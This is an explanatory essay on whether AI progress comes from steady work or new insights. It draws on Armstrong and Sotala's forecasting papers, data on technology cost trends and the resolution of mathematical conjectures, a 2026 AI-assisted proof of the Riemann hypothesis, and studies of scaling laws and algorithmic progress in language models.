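# Grind versus insight: whether AI progress comes from steady work or breakthroughs

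## What do "grind" and "insight" mean, and where does the distinction come from?

A timeline prediction gives a date by which human-level AI will exist. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's in every area. People have made such predictions since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 computers would fool human questioners about 30 percent of the time in a short typed conversation. Researchers, philosophers and journalists have since made predictions ranging from "within a few years" to "never".

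How much to trust these dates depends partly on what sort of goal human-level AI is. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California distinguished goals that can be reached by grind from those that require insight. Grind, in their terms, means applying work and resources with good reason to expect that these will be enough. An insight is a new and unexpected idea without which no amount of work will achieve the goal.

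The distinction takes up about a page of the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala restated it with ÓhÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), adding two footnotes about it. In one, they write that they knew of no publication using exactly this concept, though a 2008 book on patterns of discovery came near it. In the other, they say that the difference is one of degree. Most real projects need some of each, so the useful question about a goal is how much of the remaining work known methods can do.

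The reasoning behind the distinction is older than the terms "grind" and "insight". In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, reported that most researchers thought human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala used "grind" for progress that doesn't depend on such ideas, claimed that people can forecast it fairly well, and set a condition that anyone predicting a date has to meet.

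### The argument

Armstrong and Sotala write that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they are not doing the work themselves, because people are notoriously optimistic about their own deadlines. This holds even for fairly creative work. A video game needs design, art, programming and a lot of play-testing, and the release dates studios announce tend to be too early but are seldom absurd. Their extreme example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Thousands of engineers in many specialties contribute, and their separate successes and failures average out to a rather steady exponential curve.

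With insight, there is nothing comparable to average over. Armstrong and Sotala's examples are the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle such questions. Armstrong and Sotala granted that the age of the Riemann hypothesis was weak evidence that no proof was imminent, but any forecast would need much wider error bars than a forecast of grind.

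An AI forecaster has less to go on than a mathematician working on the Riemann hypothesis, who has an exact statement and lacks only the proof. If human-level AI needs new ideas, nobody knows what they all are, how many there are, or how close anyone has come to finding them. The timing would be easier to predict if any one of several different ideas were enough. If a single idea had a constant 2 percent chance per year of being found, the average wait would be fifty years. With five such ideas, independent of each other, the average wait for the first would be ten years, and the uncertainty would shrink in proportion. But Armstrong and Sotala add that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming that such alternatives exist.

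It would be easy to conclude from all this that a forecast based on grind deserves more trust than one based on insight. They explicitly reject that conclusion. A forecast based on grind earns its narrow error bars only if its author has made a good case that grind is sufficient. The rule becomes clearer in terms of probability, though the two papers state it only in words. Let $p$ be the chance that known methods suffice, $G(t)$ the chance of human-level AI by date $t$ if they do, and $I(t)$ the chance if they do not. Then

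$$P(\text{AI by } t) = p \cdot G(t) + (1-p) \cdot I(t)$$

Suppose a forecaster has carefully worked out that $G$ is 90 percent for some year, thinks $I$ is 20 percent for the same year, and sets $p$ at one half because they have no idea whether new insights are necessary. The overall chance is then 55 percent. Reporting 90 percent would implicitly set $p$ to 1, and computing $G$ more carefully would not fix that.

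### Three cases

Many forecasters make this mistake in predictions of a type Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster estimates some key property of the brain, such as its operations per second or its number of neurons and synapses, then extends the trend in computer hardware to find the year when machines will match it. The trend may be excellent evidence about hardware, but the step from there to AI rests on the forecaster's own judgement that a computer of that power will be enough, often with no argument given.

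In chess, someone could supply the missing premise. According to McCarthy, a program using brute force and known, reliable rules of thumb could beat a world champion if it could examine 200 million positions per second. Only speed was lacking, so a person who knew that figure could have used the hardware trend to forecast the result, but nobody had a corresponding method for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala think the case for grind does hold up for whole brain emulation. The plan is to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. It suits grind because the engineers would copy a mind that already works and would not need a theory of how it thinks. Unlike most predictions about AI, the roadmap also includes predictions that can be tested along the way. But the papers give little support for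 the endorsement. The 2012 paper leaves the analysis to a later publication, and the 2014 paper repeats the verdict in a sentence. A sceptic could ask whether neuroscientists know which features of a nerve cell the simulation has to reproduce. If they don't, and more scanning would not tell them, then this plan needs an insight too.

Armstrong and Sotala cite the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computation, for the opposite view. In an October 2012 essay in *Aeon*, Deutsch held that the laws of physics imply that AGI is possible. But io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* reported at the time that he saw virtually no progress in six decades of research, and thought the field needed a breakthrough in understanding how human thought works, with philosophers contributing to it. Armstrong and Sotala summarise this as a need for new epistemology,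 the theory of what knowledge is and how people acquire it.

Deutsch makes his main argument with an example, which the LessWrong forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes at length. In it, programmers are asked for a program that produces new explanations of dark matter. They can't specify in advance which outputs count as correct, as they could for an ordinary program, because they would already have found any explanation they could list. They would need an algorithm that can produce new explanations, and writing that algorithm was the original problem.

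One commenter in the thread was unpersuaded, arguing that creativity is a kind of search, since a program can generate hypotheses and test them against existing data, and that what remains is engineering to make the search efficient. Another replied that calling creativity "just search" is like calling dark matter "just physics", which is true but doesn't help anyone who lacks the explanation. The two agreed that nobody had an efficient method, but disagreed about whether grind, meaning more of the usual work on search and learning, would produce one or whether it would take insight.

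Deutsch's example does not fully support his argument. It shows that programmers cannot list the right answers beforehand, but they may still be able to write a test that recognises one. A proof-checking program, for instance, accepts correct proofs that nobody has yet thought of. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) can be read as a reply. It argues that a thinking being makes up and revises its own objectives, so adding more predetermined functions will never amount to generality. Whoever wants AGI, on this view, will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers still use that technique to train today's language models. Deutsch has since told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a future model would provide convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and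 how it reached the solution, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Both hardware and algorithms can improve through grind or insight. Much of the work on algorithms is grind. Chess programs, for example, improved for decades as programmers found better ways to confine the search to promising moves, while the goal and the basic scheme stayed the same. Hardware progress sometimes depends on new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala wonder whether Moore's law will keep crossing over to new chip technologies each time an old one runs out. Still, McCarthy's views show why people might equate grind with faster computers and insight with better algorithms. He thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, if only people had known how to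 program them.

The distinction between grind and insight is separate from the distinction between gradual and sudden progress. In a "Moore's law hence AI" forecast, computing power grows smoothly for decades, and AI appears once it reaches some threshold. A field's overall progress can also look smooth even though it depends on hundreds of modest insights, none of which anyone could have foreseen, so a smooth record is weak evidence that insight played no part.

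The claim that AI needs a breakthrough does not imply that AI is far away. People often hear it that way, and this confusion does the most damage. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy gave the date of human-level AI as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", a range that includes the near future, even though he said that fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. Deutsch's position also allows for early arrival. He argued, in a passage that the LessWrong thread *Creative blocks* reproduces, that since humans have general intelligence and apes lack it, the information for how to achieve it must lie in the tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. If so, the missing piece may be small, though it might work only on top of a great deal of machinery that both species share. Grind can also take a very long time. Someone could be certain that brain emulation needs no new ideas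 and still expect the scanning and simulation to take a century.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Under the rule, forecasters must show that no insight is missing. The founding document of AI research gives some reason to doubt that people inside a field can judge this well. In August 1955, four scientists asked for support for a summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their plan, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), was for ten men to work for two months on how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these if a carefully selected group spent a summer on it.

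Armstrong and colleagues examine the proposal at length as a case study but don't apply the labels of grind and insight to it, so the reading here goes beyond theirs. The proposal is laid out as a plan for grind, with a set number of people working for a set number of weeks toward an expected result. But the proposers also remark that nobody had formulated their guiding idea about language precisely or worked out examples, and they call their own conjecture about creativity and controlled randomness "clearly incomplete". They say that the major obstacle was not the capacity of the machines but their own inability to write programs that made full use of it. They therefore knew that ideas were missing, but could not know how many or how hard each would be to find.

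The proposers were about as well placed to judge as anyone. Claude Shannon had created information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design a mass-produced IBM computer, and all four had a record of finding simple models that worked for complicated problems. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this record made them confident, because the tasks on their list looked like the kind of problems they were used to solving. Computers already did arithmetic that only highly trained people could do, and nobody had yet learned that parsing an English sentence would be much harder for a machine. Every task on the list proved far more difficult than the proposers expected. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, given what people knew in 1955, the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available.

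The proposers promised an advance on one or more problems, not a thinking machine by September. But the case still shows a difficulty with the rule. People who say that no insight is missing can survey only the ideas they already have, so even experts who sincerely believe the remaining work is routine may be wrong. McCarthy seems to have drawn this lesson himself, since half a century later he was among those who declined to give a date.

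### The data, and an error in it

Armstrong and Sotala also drew on 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50 percent year if the predictor gave probabilities. The results were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Yet a suspicious number put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead: 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper counts as expert and 13 of the 33 it counts as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and the 2014 paper repeated the point.

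In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, found that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public dataset recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but not whether the predictor was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". That label seems to have covered experts who gave their intuition without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The comparison therefore counted an AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion but not on another.

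Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The share falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group lay more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8 percent for the AGI researchers. The data are sparse, but the groups differ, which contradicts the finding that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. Every group except the last still favored dates a couple of decades away. The figure of 21 in 62 describes predictions that rested on expert authority, whoever made them.

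Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data, and he traced the mistake to a miscommunication with Armstrong about how he had done so. He maintained that other evidence supported the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines, since experts disagree widely and many past predictions have failed. He added that psychologists have found that expertise develops where people get prompt feedback on their judgements, which people predicting human-level AI do not get.

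The argument about grind and insight did not use the column, and its reasoning would be the same without any of the 95 timelines. Its premises concern how projects and open problems usually go, and whether a given forecaster has shown that known methods suffice. Its weak point is the empirical claim that people forecast grind well and insight badly, which Armstrong and Sotala supported with a few examples and no measurements.

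## Can steady work be forecast, and can insight?

Researchers have gathered evidence on both halves of that claim, though none set out to test it. Forecasts of grind have been poor for single projects and much better for trends that average over many people's work. For insight, there is a rough estimate of how fast mathematicians settle famous conjectures. Armstrong and Sotala's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, was settled in November 2026.

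### Projects and trends

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took about 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. Even their average worst-case guess, 49 days, was too short. The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have overrun. People in these experiments did not underestimate how long others would take, which fits Armstrong and Sotala's remark that managers estimate well if they aren't doing the work.

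In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how large construction projects go wrong, and two colleagues compared estimated and final costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28 percent overall and 45 percent for rail, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. The planning fallacy can't fully explain this, because the planners weren't doing the construction themselves. Flyvbjerg thinks that promoters often understate costs to get a project approved.

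An error that is nearly always in the same direction is fairly easy to correct, since a planner can add the average overrun of similar past projects. So the evidence supports a weaker premise than Armstrong and Sotala's. People can forecast a project fairly well from the record of similar projects, but rather badly from the plan.

Trends do better. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well someone could have predicted the cost of a technology from nothing but its past costs. Their model generalises Moore's law. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's unit cost in year $t$. Then

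$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been. Earlier studies mostly fitted a straight line to the logarithms and treated departures from it as temporary, in which case shocks would add no more error to a forecast for twenty years ahead than to one for next year.

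To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it from the current cost. Let $e$ be the resulting error, measured in multiples of the estimated size of the yearly shocks. The average of its square is then

$$\overline{e^2} = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the drift, an error that builds up over each year of the forecast and shrinks with a longer record. The last fraction corrects for having to estimate $K$ as well.

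Some figures from the dataset give a sense of scale. The cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 per year in logarithms, or about 39 percent, with yearly shocks of 0.24, over 38 years of data. Putting these into the formula, a ten-year forecast has the cost falling to about 1/150 of its starting value, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 either way. At that rate of decline, a factor of 2.4 is less than two years of progress, so a price expected in ten years would typically arrive within two years of its date. Aluminium has a similarly long record, but its cost fell by only 2 percent a year with shocks of 8 percent. The same calculation gives a typical error of about fifteen years in the date. Trends therefore give good dates only where progress is fast compared with its noise. (Both calculations ignore the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next, for which Farmer and Lafond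 add a correction.)

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting the years after a past date as if they had not yet happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and DNA sequencing. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes, and the formula predicts large errors from so short a record, about 14 times the yearly shock at twenty years. Once the model allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the actual errors across technologies and horizons fell close to a single predicted distribution. So a forecaster can say in advance roughly how wrong a forecast is likely to be. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that prices in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

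They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They sorted the technologies using each one's full record, which a forecaster in 1960 would not have had. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells both date from the 1950s. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013, while for several decades expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of roughly three. The test therefore shows that established trends tend to continue, but it provides little evidence about which new technologies will develop such a trend.

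Wright's law forecasts cost from total production, a rough measure of work, instead of from years. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up by Lafond, Farmer and others, compared it with the law based on years and found that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size, so counting production instead of years did little to improve the forecasts.

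### Famous conjectures

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts researchers listed mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and, if it had been settled, when, and updated the list in 2020. They then estimated what share remain open after a given number of years, counting each unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least until the present. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

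An exponential curve is what a constant hazard rate would produce. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, and here it comes to about 0.6 percent a year. The chance of a proof within $t$ years is then

$$P(\text{proof within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - 2^{-t/117}$$

That gives about 8 percent for any 14-year period, the time from Armstrong and Sotala's paper to 2026. About 37 percent of such conjectures would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so its long survival is not unusual.

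These numbers are nearly useless for predicting when a single conjecture will be proved, because the middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from about 9 years to about 500. But someone with a list of fifty conjectures could expect about four proofs, give or take two, in 14 years, assuming that the conjectures are proved independently of one another. Armstrong and Sotala were right that a single insight gives a forecaster nothing to average over, but a forecaster can average over a large class of insights.

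Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, especially if it was solved very recently. Very hard conjectures may also be more famous. Too many solved conjectures in the sample would make the half-life look too short, and too many hard ones would make it look too long, so it isn't clear whether the estimate is too high or too low. There are also few data points at the far end of the curve.

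A constant hazard would also mean that a conjecture's age doesn't help predict when it will be solved. Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of the Riemann hypothesis was weak evidence against an early proof. This makes sense if conjectures differ in difficulty, because the old ones still open would tend to be the hard ones. In that case the curve should flatten with age. It doesn't noticeably flatten, but there are too few old conjectures in the data to rule this out.

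Individual mathematicians have sometimes guessed well. The blog Computational Complexity (2022) credits the number theorist Larry Washington with correctly predicting when Fermat's Last Theorem would be proved. Washington also told the blogger, who is about ten years younger, that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in the blogger's lifetime but not in his own. It is still unproven.

### One idea or a hundred

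If a class of insights is predictable, then a goal that needs many of them might be too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a goal is on average 30 years away and needs some number of ideas, one after another, each with a constant hazard rate.

| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | Standard deviation of the total | Middle 90 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 1.5 to 90 years |
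| 10 | 3 years | 9.5 years | 16 to 47 years |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 25 to 35 years |

The arrival of each idea in the bottom row is as hard to predict, relative to its average wait, as the arrival of the single idea in the top row. But early and late arrivals largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the total wait is the average total wait divided by the square root of the number of ideas. This is why a project that needs a hundred small insights looks like steady work from the outside.

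The example makes the strong assumptions that the forecaster knows how many ideas are missing and how fast people find them, and that delays in finding one idea are unrelated to delays in finding another. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the number is either 50 or 150, with equal chances. The average is still 30 years, but the standard deviation rises from 3 years to about 15. The Dartmouth proposers of 1955 were in roughly this position, because they had no count of the missing ideas. A shared cause of delay harms the forecast just as much. If funding falls and every idea takes twice as long, the total doubles to 60 years, and averaging over many ideas doesn't reduce the error.

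### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. In a March 2026 interview, the mathematician Terence Tao gave the usual reason for thinking a proof would need insight: mathematicians were fairly sure it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked (reported in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

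AI systems got closer over the following months, but it was hard to tell how close. In August, Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that a research version of its model Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude had tried some 650 ideas that failed, and the number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from the successful methods to a proof of the full hypothesis.

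On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros some fixed distance away from where they would make estimates of the primes least accurate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In hindsight, the proof was the best available warning that an AI system could find the kind of connection Tao had described by recombining what number theorists already knew.

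On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes who did what. Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he found the right full-scale situation in which to use them. He says Claude far outpaced him from there. He mentions "tens" of striking contributions and describes one.

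It concerns Stepanov's older proof of a related statement about curves, which uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity. Such polynomials vanish many times over at the same point, as $(x-1)^3$ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which Alpöge expected would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

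The statement also makes clear that the argument took far more mathematics than Alpöge had once imagined. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, adds that a prose draft exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof. Maier's timeline runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

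The first version was longer than it needed to be. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Hardly anyone had expected a proof in 2026. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days before, and that Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. In July the Metaculus estimate had still been in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there rarely update. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

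Forecasters who gave wide ranges did better than their central dates suggest. In June 2026, the median forecast on a Metaculus (2024) question about when an AI working alone would solve a Millennium problem was December 2035, but forecasters also gave a 26.5 percent chance of this happening before 2030. In February, traders in a tiny play-money market, copied in Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of a published proof by 2028 at about one in four, most of it for humans and AI working together. Armstrong and Sotala had recommended this sort of wide error bar for insights.

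Mowshowitz reports that a user also asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, and it answered 0.05 percent. The half-life of 117 years implies about 0.065 percent for 40 days, so the answer was close to the historical rate. But that rate came from a period when only humans were looking for proofs.

Whether this turned insight into grind depends on what people had good reason to expect beforehand. The Riemann hypothesis was not grind by that test, since neither the experts nor the markets gave good reason to expect that more work with Claude would be enough. The way the proof was produced doesn't look like routine computation either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's contrast between OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, and Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude. Persiflage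 (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post by a number theorist, doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. If skill played a large part, buying more computing power would not reliably have produced the proof.

A higher hazard rate describes the change better. It also makes dates easier to predict in one sense. With an average wait of 30 years, the middle 90 percent of outcomes spans almost a century, as in the table above, but with an average of 2 years it runs from about five weeks to six years. The wait is just as random relative to its average, but for most planning purposes six years of uncertainty is no worse than an ordinary large project's.

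This helps only if forecasters know the new rate, and so far they don't. Some people reacted to the proof by saying that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought, which would make the proof weaker evidence about other problems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. Earlier AI systems might have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit them, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test years in advance. That answers the worry about selection, though one proof is still very little data for estimating a rate.

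P versus NP, Armstrong and Sotala's other example, was still open in late November. In the week after the announcement, the real-money market price for the problem being resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

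## Which has driven AI progress, and what do today's timelines assume?

Most measurements of AI progress concern language models, because researchers can track their progress with a single number. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers, teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

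Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower loss means better predictions. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens, also called log-perplexity.

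### Scaling laws and algorithmic progress

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the run. Researchers at DeepMind published the most widely used version in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it learns from. $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and the other constants come from the fit. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Each doubling of $N$ and $D$ reduces the loss by less than the one before, but by a predictable amount.

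Scaling is about as close to pure grind as AI research gets, since a developer can use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool partly for this reason (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But people who make timelines care about abilities, and scaling laws predict loss. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

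Developers can also reach the same loss with less computing power by using better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its speed from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using their scores on standard collections of text. They modified the scaling law so that a model from year $Y$ behaves as if it were larger than it is:

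$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g(Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year and $g$ is the yearly rate of improvement. They treated data the same way, with its own rate. On their preferred fit, the computing power needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months compounds to a gain of about 190-fold, while halving every 4.5 months compounds to about 17 million-fold.

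Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, using a slightly faster average rate from their ten best models. The computing power used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale somewhat more than half of the progress came from using more of it. They caution that they never directly observed a gain that large in their data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares the eight-month figure with two similar estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The 6-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

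### One large step or many small ones

A few large steps can produce a steady rate of improvement, even though steadiness suggests many small ones. The obvious candidate for a large step is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all of today's language models use. Ho and colleagues estimated that it improved models as much as having 7.2 times the computing power would, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

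Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arrived at a much larger share by running experiments. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements and the switch to transformers together gave a 7.9-fold reduction at small scale, less than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate estimates would give.

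They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls with computing power $C$ as $C^{-a}$ for LSTMs and as $C^{-b}$ for transformers, with $b$ larger than $a$. The factor by which a transformer saves computing power is then

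$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

where $k$ is a constant. This factor keeps growing as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything further. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers was worth 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data added 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted added 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, of which the switch to transformers makes up 72 percent on a logarithmic scale.

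One idea from 2017, the transformer, can look like year after year of algorithmic progress when budgets rise steadily. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

Ho and colleagues' model could hardly have shown this, because they assumed that the transformer gave the same proportional benefit at every scale and modeled other progress as a smooth exponential. Any benefit that grew with scale would probably have been counted as part of the smooth trend. They did test for a change of pace and found a pronounced difference before and after the start of 2017, but not for other cutoff years. They warn that their data could easily miss smaller changes.

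The larger share credited to the transformer is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending their curves by several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the exponents would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, which might do better with equal tuning. Gundlach and colleagues' total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and that gap could include many small improvements.

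They ran no experiments on training data, where much of the recent grind may be. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's best public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's best public dataset. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Collecting and filtering text looks a lot like grind. But the comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared, and it uses small models, which would benefit little from improvements that need scale.

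Together, these studies suggest that a rare insight set the direction and a great deal of grind, in chips, data and small refinements, followed from it. I put more weight on that pattern than on any of the percentages.

### The break in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)). The paper fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

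Nine months of progress at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong within a year. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, described earlier, allows for permanent shocks but assumes a constant underlying rate of change, and here the rate seems to have changed. The scaling law gives no reason to expect such a speedup from steady growth in budgets, since equal percentage increases in $N$ and $D$ bring ever smaller reductions in loss.

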